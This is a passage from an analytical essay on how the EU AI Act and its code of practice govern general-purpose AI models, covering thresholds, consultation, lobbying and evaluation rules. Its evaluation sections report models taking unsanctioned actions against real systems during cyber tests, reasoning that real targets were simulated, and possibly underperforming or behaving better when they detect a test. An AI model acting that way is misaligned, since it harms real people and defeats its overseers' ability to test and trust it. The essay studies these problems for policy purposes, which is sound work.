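Lawmakers expected the compute threshold to go out of date, so Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect better algorithms or hardware, and to add benchmarks and other indicators. The threshold was still 10²⁵ as of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Raising it would relieve developers whose models have fallen behind the frontier, but would also increase the number of efficient models that nobody has to examine. Lowering it would do the opposite. No single number can correct both errors, so the Commission's power to designate models has become more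 important than it would seem from the threshold alone.

The definition of high-impact capabilities has a similar weakness, because it compares each model with the best ones available. A model that could help with a cyberattack in 2024 can still do so in 2026, even if newer models are much better at it. The European Commission defended a moving standard partly by arguing that society may adapt to more advanced models. That is plausible for cyberattacks, because defenders can repair known flaws, but less plausible for a model that gives useful help with biological weapons.

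### Does Article 55 prescribe a method?

Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attack.

The article requires evaluations to use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Gebru and colleagues had argued a year earlier that no stable state of the art existed. On its own, the phrase seems to encourage the outcome they feared, in which a developer runs familiar benchmarks, files the scores and treats the evaluation as complete.

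The rest of the text makes that reading hard to defend. Article 55 specifies no protocol, and it includes adversarial testing, which is an open-ended search for failures. The documentation annex in the Council of the EU's text lets providers base their evaluations on available public protocols "or otherwise" on other methods. Providers must describe their criteria, their metrics and how they looked for the model's limitations. The duty to assess and mitigate risks is separate from the duty to evaluate, so a provider whose model passes every standard test must still deal with the risk if it has good reason to think the model can help attack a power grid.

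Article 55 therefore sets some requirements for the evaluation method but leaves others to write it. The word "standardised" makes it harder for a provider to invent an easy test for its own model, but it may also discourage the use of a good new test until a recognised body has adopted it. Which effect is stronger depends on who writes the protocols and how quickly they revise them.

The article does not require an outside tester, so under the Act itself the developer of a general-purpose AI model can plan the test, run it and write up the result. A recital calls for adversarial testing, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", but recitals help to interpret a law and cannot create duties. The final text is weaker than the Parliament's, which at least listed the use of independent experts as a suitable method. In the Indian experiment on pollution audits, independence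 made a large difference to what auditors reported.

Incident reporting has a different gap. The European Commission's edition defines a serious incident as one that leads to harm, such as a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. If testers discover that a model would help with an attack, but nobody has yet been hurt, the definition does not cover the finding. The provider would have to address it in its risk assessment, but Article 55 alone would not require the provider to report it to the AI Office as an incident.

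The recitals reflect the concerns of both camps that had opposed an exemption. They list chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and models that copy themselves as possible systemic risks, along with discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy. But the legal definition is narrower, because a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. A provider could argue that bias against Muslim applicants already appeared in GPT-3 and is therefore not specific to the most advanced models. This argument is strange because it would excuse a harm for being common, but it fits the wording fairly well.

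### Codes of practice

Lawmakers left the details to codes of practice under Article 56. The AI Office had to encourage providers and others to draw up these codes, which had to cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. That included the types and sources of systemic risk and the procedures for assessing and managing it. Each code should set clear objectives and, where appropriate, indicators that show whether providers have met them.

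The Commission can approve a code and give it general validity in the EU. Lawmakers adopted the instrument that France, Germany and Italy preferred and the executives' idea of leaving technical detail to specialists. But they kept the statutory duties for any developer that rejects the code.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the code's drafters had only nine months, until 2 May 2025, to settle questions on which researchers had disagreed for years. If no adequate code was ready by August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself. Providers therefore had a reason to take part, since they might have had less influence over the Commission's rules.

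Article 56 gives participants different roles in drafting a code. In the Council of the EU's text, the AI Office may invite all providers and the relevant national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society organisations, academics, downstream companies and independent experts "may support the process". The codes must take account of the interests of everyone affected, including the job applicant at the end of the chain, but the article doesn't give the applicant a place in the drafting or the applicant's representatives a vote. The AI Office decided how much influence they had.

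## Who was consulted on the detailed rules, 2024 to 2026

Nearly 1,000 participants helped draft the code of practice, many more than Article 56 required the AI Office to involve. Gebru and colleagues had asked for wide consultation in 2023. But people want wide consultation for different reasons, and a process that serves one purpose may do little for the others.

### The arguments about consulting widely

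Outsiders know about harms that developers don't see. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned in its comments on the first draft that a rule against "large-scale" discrimination could lead providers to neglect small minorities (CDT, 2024). Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* describes how the organisation published guidance for model developers in 2023 and received public comments on it. Commenters pointed out that other companies share responsibility for openly released models, so the organisation wrote separate recommendations for them. Written comments are enough to report such problems, because a good point is just as useful if only one person makes it.

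People affected by a model also have a claim to be heard, even if they tell the experts nothing new. A job applicant rejected by CV-screening software did not choose the software and could not refuse it. Collecting comments from such people is not enough unless somebody also answers them.

Wide consultation can also stop companies from setting their own test, but only if outsiders can see what the companies are asking for and have time to object before the text is final.

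One objection to this consultation is that it takes time. The drafters asked for an extension in February 2025 so that the next draft could reflect the feedback, according to Euronews (2025), and the final code came about ten weeks late. The code was still written quickly for a set of detailed technical rules. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, expect the European standards bodies to need up to three years to write the AI Act's technical standards.

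Open processes also favour whoever can afford to attend. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a source at a non-profit says that the big technology firms have more policy staff than all the civil society groups combined. This is a good reason to pay for weaker groups to take part, or to reserve places for them, but not to consult fewer people, since the companies would get access anyway.

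Some questions need specialists, such as whether a test would reveal that a model can help someone make a pathogen. But specialists have no special authority on which harms matter most or how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office responded by having independent experts write the code and letting everyone else comment on it.

### Drafting the code

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024 and held the first plenary online on 30 September. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the plan for four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical ways of reducing that risk, and governance. Each group would discuss three drafts, and participants could also comment in writing.

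Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. The AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests in the matter. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Rishi Bommasani, who had co-led Stanford's 2023 test of ten developers.

Providers of general-purpose AI models also had their own workshops with the chairs. The first was on 23 October 2024, so providers could discuss the approach with the drafters three weeks before the first draft came out. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* dates that draft to 14 November. The chairs based it on the workshop and on 427 written submissions from a public consultation.

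The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justifies the workshops by noting that the code is addressed mainly to providers. This is reasonable up to a point, because only a provider's own staff can say whether a proposed test fits how they develop models. Who said what was confidential, but the AI Office promised to send summary minutes to all participants.

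Participants sent 354 responses to the first draft. The chairs published the second on 19 December 2024 and asked for comments by 15 January. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that its drafters had little time and may have left parts unchanged only because they had not reached them. The third draft came out on 11 March 2025, with comments due by 30 March, after which the chairs finished the text in private.

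The Act's deadline of 2 May passed without a code. The Commission published the final version on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties on providers began. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents national governments, then confirmed that the code was adequate, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

### Complaints about access

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl investigated the drafting in the spring of 2025. They found that fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the list for the provider workshops. About 350 other organisations could not attend these workshops. In the working groups, these organisations had to submit questions in advance through an online tool. Others could vote for the questions, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular.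 Participants could not unmute themselves or type comments in meetings, but they could react with emojis.

Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said officials told them at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers Council asked for a full list of participants but never received one. She wrote down the names she saw on the screen and later looked them up to find possible allies.

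The Commission denied any favouritism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that all participants could take part "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This seems inconsistent with the Commission's web page, which says that providers attended workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation". Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a better defence. He thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society.

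Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying and relied partly on anonymous sources. The Commission's pages confirm the separate workshops, but only the anonymous sources support the claim that the other participants never received the promised minutes.

The group also looked into the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. All three had ties to model providers. Wavestone, for instance, won a partner award from Microsoft in late 2024, while it was working on the code. According to the group's sources, the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the group that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The group gave no example of a summary that misrepresented a comment.

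Companies also complained. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". It was right about the numbers, since providers were fewer than one in ten of the approved organisations. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called the draft rules overly prescriptive and described the working groups as "led by members of civil society".

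But participants did not vote on the code, so the size of each group mattered little. Providers had more leverage than the others because the code is voluntary and they could refuse to sign it. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that a code without the companies' signatures would be "a joke". Reporters Without Borders walked out in protest, and the drafting continued without it.

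The copyright rules became less favourable to authors and publishers during drafting. Early drafts required providers to carry out "due diligence" on datasets they got from others, but the third draft required only "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Google and Microsoft had objected that the earlier wording would make them prove their compliance. The writers' council disagreed, because an author who can't find out which books a company used can't prove anything. In a private complaint to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, the council also called the procedure "rushed". Torchio and Goodger found that the final copyright measures mostly cover data that companies collect by crawling the web.

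The last months of drafting are the hardest to judge. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote in June that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of the drafting. The US government had also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. Members of the working groups told Torchio and Goodger that the Commission became much less open around the time of the third draft. Torchio and Goodger still concluded that it had mostly managed the process skilfully.

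### What happened to discrimination

The code's most demanding steps apply to the systemic risks that a provider identifies, so the list of risks it must include matters a great deal. The first draft listed six, including large-scale illegal discrimination. CDT asked the chairs to delete "large-scale" and "illegal". Besides its point about small minorities, it argued that "illegal" was a poor limit because nobody yet knew how anti-discrimination law applied to these models.

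In the second draft, the chairs kept the category and both adjectives. They added the example of companies that build on a model and may pass its discriminatory patterns on to many products, which closely fits the CV-screening firm. A provider would have had to assess this risk and decide what level of it was unacceptable. The chairs put privacy and other fundamental rights in a weaker group of "additional risks for consideration". The draft still lists discrimination among the main risks, although Torchio and Goodger write that it had already been made optional there.

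Google and Microsoft wanted discrimination moved to the weaker group. Corporate Europe Observatory saw papers in which both companies made this request to national governments in identical words, which suggests coordination, or perhaps a shared template from a trade association. The chairs made this change in the third draft, which required a provider to select discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model.

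The chairs' reason, quoted in CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), was that such risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as those on data protection and online platforms. The chairs could also point to the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a link to high-impact capabilities.

CDT replied that the other laws leave large gaps. The EU's platform law requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users. The Act's high-risk rules would fall on the small CV-screening firm, which cannot fix the model. Under the same draft, the large company did not have to tell the firm how it had looked for bias. CDT also cited research in which larger models handled African-American English better but were more biased against it.

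CDT was right about the gaps. Its argument about capabilities is weaker, because the research covers only one kind of bias.

Civil society participants warned in a joint letter that outside assessors would examine only the risks a provider had selected (CDT, 2025). Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, wrote to the Commission expressing "grave concern" about the drafts, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

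The chairs then partly reversed this change. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the final code on systemic risk, requires a provider to consider non-discrimination, privacy and other fundamental rights when it lists the risks its model could pose. The provider then decides which of these risks are systemic. Only four risks always count as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

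| Text | Discrimination | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Systemic risk, if large-scale and illegal | Provider may add it |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Systemic risk, if large-scale and illegal | Provider must consider it |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional list | Optional list |
| Final code, July 2025 | Provider must consider it, then decides whether it is systemic | Provider must consider it, then decides whether it is systemic |

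If the large company's model scores Muslim applicants lower, the company has to consider this under the final code, but it can still dismiss the risk on the grounds that older models had the same bias. Torchio and Goodger note that providers must document how they identify risks, so the AI Office could at least challenge the company's conclusion.

The biggest change matches the companies' request exactly, and the partial reversal came after the protests. But the chairs also had a legal argument for the change. They seem to have believed it, because in their closing statement they urged the Commission to apply the duties only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". Both the lobbying and the wording of the Act favoured the change, and nothing the chairs published shows which mattered more. CDT's request to widen the category failed in the second draft, though both adjectives are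 missing from the final text. Benifei welcomed the finished code, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

### The standards committees

The code is meant to last only until harmonised standards replace it. The Commission has asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the AI Act's standards. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, which send experts to the committees and vote on the finished texts. A company or campaign group that wants to influence the standards usually has to go through one of these national bodies.

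The main burden of taking part is time. Experts generally take part at their employer's expense, which a large company can easily afford. Civil society groups often had only one or two people to follow the entire nine-month drafting of the code. Standards that take three years would need the same people for four times as long. Social Europe, an online magazine, warned in late 2023 that these bodies would give large technology companies another way to influence the law. AlgorithmWatch shared this concern.

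The code may also shape later standards. In their joint letter, the civil society participants said they feared that a standard modelled on the third draft would mention fundamental rights only for information. The final code is better in this respect, but a standards committee that started from the code's four fixed risks would still leave discrimination to each provider's judgement.

### The Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum

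On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed two bodies to advise on enforcement (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The Scientific Panel has 60 experts and deals mainly with general-purpose AI models. The Advisory Forum has 174 appointed members from industry, civil society and universities and can advise on almost any part of the Act.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's more specific powers. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model if a majority of its members (31 of the 60) agree. If a member working on a task needs information from a provider, a third of the panel (20 members) must support the request. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and only the Commission can send it to the provider. The Commission pays members only for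 tasks the AI Office has requested, so they are not paid for alerts they prepare on their own initiative.

Members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Four of them (Bengio, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald) were among the thirteen who wrote the code. These four know the code better than almost anyone but may be slower than an outsider to see its faults.

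The panel's work so far leans towards catastrophic risk. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people had lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. The European Commission's page about the panel lists expertise in areas such as capability testing, misuse and cyberattacks, but does not mention discrimination. If three members ask, the chair can arrange hearings with outside groups, where the panel could learn about harms its members don't study.

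Applications to join the Forum closed in September 2025. More than 700 candidates had applied, according to FRA (2026), the EU's fundamental rights agency. Seven months later, ECNL (2026), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, complained in a joint letter that the AI Office had still not announced the members. By the time the Forum first met, on 19 June 2026, the Commission had already published its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, and the amendment of the Act was nearly finished. FRA has a permanent seat, as do the EU's cybersecurity agency and the three European standards bodies. Future of Life Institute's *The Advisory Forum* describes the Forum's role as giving advice and technical expertise, so the Commission can ignore the Forum's recommendations.

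ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 members from registered non-profits, about a fifth of the total, and argues that this falls short of the balance the Act requires. The count is only a rough measure of public-interest representation, because a trade association can also be a non-profit and a university researcher may well speak for the public interest. ECNL, which itself has a seat, also asks whether the Commission will treat the Forum as "box-ticking" participation. Gebru and colleagues had the same worry about evaluation.

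The Forum adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs at its second meeting, on 16 November 2026. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT's European office will represent non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata will represent commercial members. Members were still discussing possible topics, including AI companions and AI agents.

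### How to tell whether consultation had any influence

A change that follows a comment is weak evidence that the comment caused it, since the drafters may have planned the change anyway. Influence would be easier to trace if officials published the comments with their reasons for accepting or rejecting them. The chairs did some of this in the second draft. For example, they explained that they had dropped a requirement for safety reports to match a company's internal documents after respondents warned that it might lead lawyers to restrict staff who wanted to research risks. Readers could judge this argument but could not find out who had made it.

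Stronger evidence would be a change that providers opposed and that a group with no power to walk away had requested. Outside testing comes close. Companies pushed back against it, according to one of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, and the final code still requires it in many cases. But the chairs may have wanted it from the start. The chairs did not get everything they wanted, though. The second draft's separate commitment to protect whistleblowers is missing from the final code, and the chairs' closing statement listed such protection among the gaps the Commission still had to fill.

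The Forum has a chance to influence the Commission's template for the fundamental rights impact assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out. The Commission is taking comments on the draft until 15 January 2027. If the Forum publishes its advice, anyone can compare the draft with the final template and see which of the Forum's suggestions the Commission accepted.

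## What evaluation the code of practice requires and what tests can show, 2025 to 2026

The code's drafters had to turn Article 55's phrase "reflecting the state of the art" into something a company could follow. Their safety and security chapter, which covers only models with systemic risk, mostly sets goals, such as "high scientific and technical rigour", and requires providers to explain how they met them. It names no benchmarks. This approach avoids the narrow official test that Gebru and colleagues had warned about, but it also gives a company that wants to do little some room to argue that it has done enough.

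Following the code helps a provider argue that it complied with the Act, but it is unclear how much. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) says signatories get a presumption of conformity. But the Act grants that presumption only for following harmonised standards, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes, so the AI Office can still judge a signatory's evaluation on its merits.

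### Identifying the risks

Suppose the large company in the CV-screening example has nearly finished training a model well above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The code requires it to have a framework, a document describing how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template with example wording and placeholders, but cautioned that the template did not necessarily reflect what METR considers a good framework. The template can save a newcomer weeks of work, but it also lets a company produce a respectable framework before testing anything, so a framework alone is weak evidence of safety.

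The company then lists the risks its model could pose. It must include cyberattacks, one of the four risks that always count as systemic. For each risk it writes scenarios, such as a small criminal group using the model to break into a firm's network.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* observes that the descriptions of the four fixed risks barely mention fundamental rights, except under harmful manipulation. The evaluation rules below therefore cover bias against Muslim applicants only if the company itself classifies it as a systemic risk.

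### Evaluating the model

For each risk on its final list, the company must evaluate the model. In the text that the European Commission published, the possible methods include question sets, benchmarks, red teaming, simulations and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. The company can choose among them, but its evaluations need three qualities:

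- Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test setting. A company can show it with large samples, repeated runs, a close reading of the model's output, and checks that the test questions were not in the training data.
- External validity means that the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. One way to show it is to document how the test differs from real conditions.
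- Reproducibility means that other researchers can get consistent results from the same data, code and settings.

The evaluations must also be "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. Best practice is whatever providers of such models accept as the best way to assess risk. The standard therefore rises as providers and researchers improve their methods, but may stay low where they all neglect the same problem.

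A model can often do more than a quick test shows. Elicitation means drawing out its full ability, for example with better tools, more computing time or extra training on the task. The company's elicitation must at least match what the attackers in its scenarios could do. If they could spend weeks building software around the model, testing it with a few typed prompts is not adequate. Where appropriate, testers should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses to attack a network may still be able to do it.

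For every systemic risk, the code requires the company to include open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour that nobody planned to measure.

An incident in July 2026 shows why it is needed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. Each model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, and its score would show only whether it had succeeded. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI found out because its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

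| Demand | What the code fixes | What it leaves to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour | Three qualities that results must have | How to demonstrate them |
| Elicitation | A minimum level, set by the attackers in the scenarios | Which techniques to use and when to stop |
| Open-ended testing | That it takes place | Who does it, for how long and where they look |
| Time and staff | At least 20 business days as a guide for most evaluations, with examples of suitable qualifications | Budgets and the depth of access |
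| External evaluators | That they take part, with two exceptions | Which evaluators to appoint |

### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

A company that wants a ready-made test will probably start with published benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined their construct validity, which is how far a score supports claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. The researchers used keywords and a language model to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 522. Then 29 experts checked these by hand and reviewed the 445 that met the criteria.

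Of the papers, 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and at least 27% took some of their questions from whatever data was easy to get. If a benchmark reuses questions from a maths exam that bans calculators, for example, the examiners will have chosen numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's high score may hide a weakness with harder numbers.

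Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The code gives statistical significance as an example of rigour, so in this respect it sets a higher standard than researchers usually meet.

These percentages are rough, because when two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The papers also date from 2024 or earlier, and companies may design their private tests for dangerous abilities more carefully. But those tests share at least one problem with the benchmarks, about a fifth of which required answers in a specific format that can itself be hard for a model. If a model gets the format wrong in a test for dangerous abilities, it looks safer than it is.

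### Models that notice a test

The code's definition of deception includes a model detecting that it is being evaluated and deliberately underperforming. Providers must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise this risk, but there is no established method for doing so.

After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues rebuilt AISI's test as a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Claude Mythos 5, the Anthropic model responsible for most of the unsanctioned actions, frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

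AISI (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

An example shows why this is hard to settle. Suppose an older model attacks in 30 of 100 runs and never mentions being tested. A newer one attacks in 10 of 100 and mentions being tested in 70. If all 10 attacks came in the other 30 runs, the newer model attacked in a third of the runs where it showed no suspicion, which is no better than the older model. If the attacks were spread evenly over all 100 runs, the improvement would look real, though the newer model could still have noticed some tests without mentioning them.

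Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to look for unspoken awareness of being tested. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, these readings suggested that such awareness had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company reported little about how this changed the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because a model may behave better if it thinks someone is watching, or worse if it thinks nobody real can get hurt, as Mythos 5 seems to have done. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning refers to the simulation.

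### Outside evaluators

Independent external evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk, alongside the company's own staff. They need expertise in the risk, and they must not depend on the company financially or take instructions from it on their conclusions. But the company chooses them, as employers in New York choose their auditors, and only has to explain its choice to the AI Office.

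A company can go without outside evaluators if it searches early for qualified ones, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

It can also go without them if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, an exception that depends heavily on benchmarks. Apart from minor differences, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The exception also requires that the company foresees no materially different route to harm and knows of no change in the model's behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. A reference model that was already on the market when the code came out in July 2025 need not have gone through the full assessment.

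Whether any outsider tests a model before release can therefore depend partly on a few benchmark scores. The benchmarks measure abilities, so a model with the same abilities as the reference model but a stronger tendency to misuse them could qualify for the exception if the company had not noticed the difference. This exception seems the most likely of all the evaluation rules to produce checkbox compliance. It should matter less for each company's most advanced model, which will usually score higher than any model the company could use as a reference.

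External evaluators also need enough access to find problems. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these evaluators often get limited access, little information and not much time, and that the code does not specify what "appropriate" access means. The code gives some guidance, including the 20 business days and a list of technical access that evaluators might need. But many items on the list apply only "as appropriate", so evaluators who get less access than they wanted may have trouble proving a breach.

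There is some evidence that outside review helps, even before the reviewer reports anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth incident in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

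In a November 2026 review, METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's research was accelerating. Such an error matters under the code because providers have to estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk, and faster research would bring that date forward. METR could be wrong too, but someone who read only the company's report would not have known there was anything to dispute.

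Outside evaluators also make mistakes. The same outside partner built all the tests in which Anthropic's four incidents occurred, and a configuration error connected the models to the internet. AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its July test.

Besides any evaluators it hires before release, a company following the code must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model after release, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. They must also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators have more freedom than an auditor hired by a client usually has, though the company still sets the criteria for choosing them.

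### Risk tiers and tests that age

The company next compares its results with risk tiers, the levels of capability defined in its framework. One tier for cyberattacks might be the ability to break into a small firm's network without human help. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model can do. The code does not specify where to set the tiers or how much risk is acceptable. The company must justify its choices and leave a safety margin for errors, such as a test that failed to draw out the model's full ability.

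A tier tied to one test can become useless quickly. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by 1 December the two OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run.

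EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with an unrelated technical fault stopping the twelfth. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

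The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Alert defenders might have stopped them. Even so, a test that had been too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol could no longer distinguish between the two newer models.

The result was still useful. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now. A bad result in a required evaluation should likewise lead somebody to act.

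The code has several provisions to keep reports and frameworks up to date. A company must update its report on a model if the model's abilities change materially, or if better evaluation methods undermine the earlier assessment. It must normally send an update on its most capable models every six months, and must review its framework at least once a year. If the company had made AISI's small network its highest tier, it would have had to set a higher one in April for a model like Mythos Preview, and might have needed a still higher one eight months later.

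### Reducing and reporting the risk

If the company finds a risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead. It must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It must also test the safeguards, including against attempts to bypass them with prompts or remove them with further training.

The code's rules on preventing theft of the model are much more specific than those on evaluation. They list multi-factor authentication, background checks and encryption with at least 256-bit security, though a company may use other measures that achieve the same objective. For safeguards within the model, the code gives only examples, such as filtering the training data. This difference makes sense because security engineers have had decades to settle on basic measures, while developers have far less experience of making a model reliably refuse dangerous requests.

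Before releasing a model, the company writes a report for the AI Office. In it, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, explain how it drew out the model's abilities, and attach any available reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the company releases the model. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit most of the detail up to 15 business days late.

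The company must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This requirement is easy to check but gives limited protection. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs in AISI's July test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Five transcripts drawn at random from those 43 would include none of the nine about 29% of the time. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 100, five samples will miss it about 95% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The company must also send transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk, but it can do this only if it notices them.

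The requirement to report all relevant results is more important, because selective reporting can make an accurate test misleading. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. It found that some large companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. It identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies, but their affiliation does not change the statistical problem.

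Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each score has a typical random error of 10 points. The highest-scoring one will, on average, score about 20 points above its true level, even though the company used the same fair procedure for each version and falsified nothing. Real versions differ in quality, so part of the top version's lead may be genuine, but an outsider who sees only one score cannot tell how much. A company testing for dangerous abilities would want a low score, and could get one by testing several versions and reporting only the lowest result.

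This is the closest case so far to the gaming that Gebru and colleagues predicted in 2023, though the ranking was voluntary and the companies wanted publicity. Under the code, the AI Office should see the other relevant results, but the public may see only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Even a complete set of results reflects many decisions by the company. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This slightly overstates the problem for companies that signed the code, since they must record key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request. But a company could still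 describe its tests fully without explaining why it ran 20 attempts rather than 200.

### How a goal becomes a checklist

Commitment 8 of the code shows how a broad goal gets narrower as people try to apply it. Under Measure 8.1, a company must "clearly define responsibilities" for managing systemic risk at every level. The code then describes an arrangement that, as appropriate to the risks, counts as meeting the measure:

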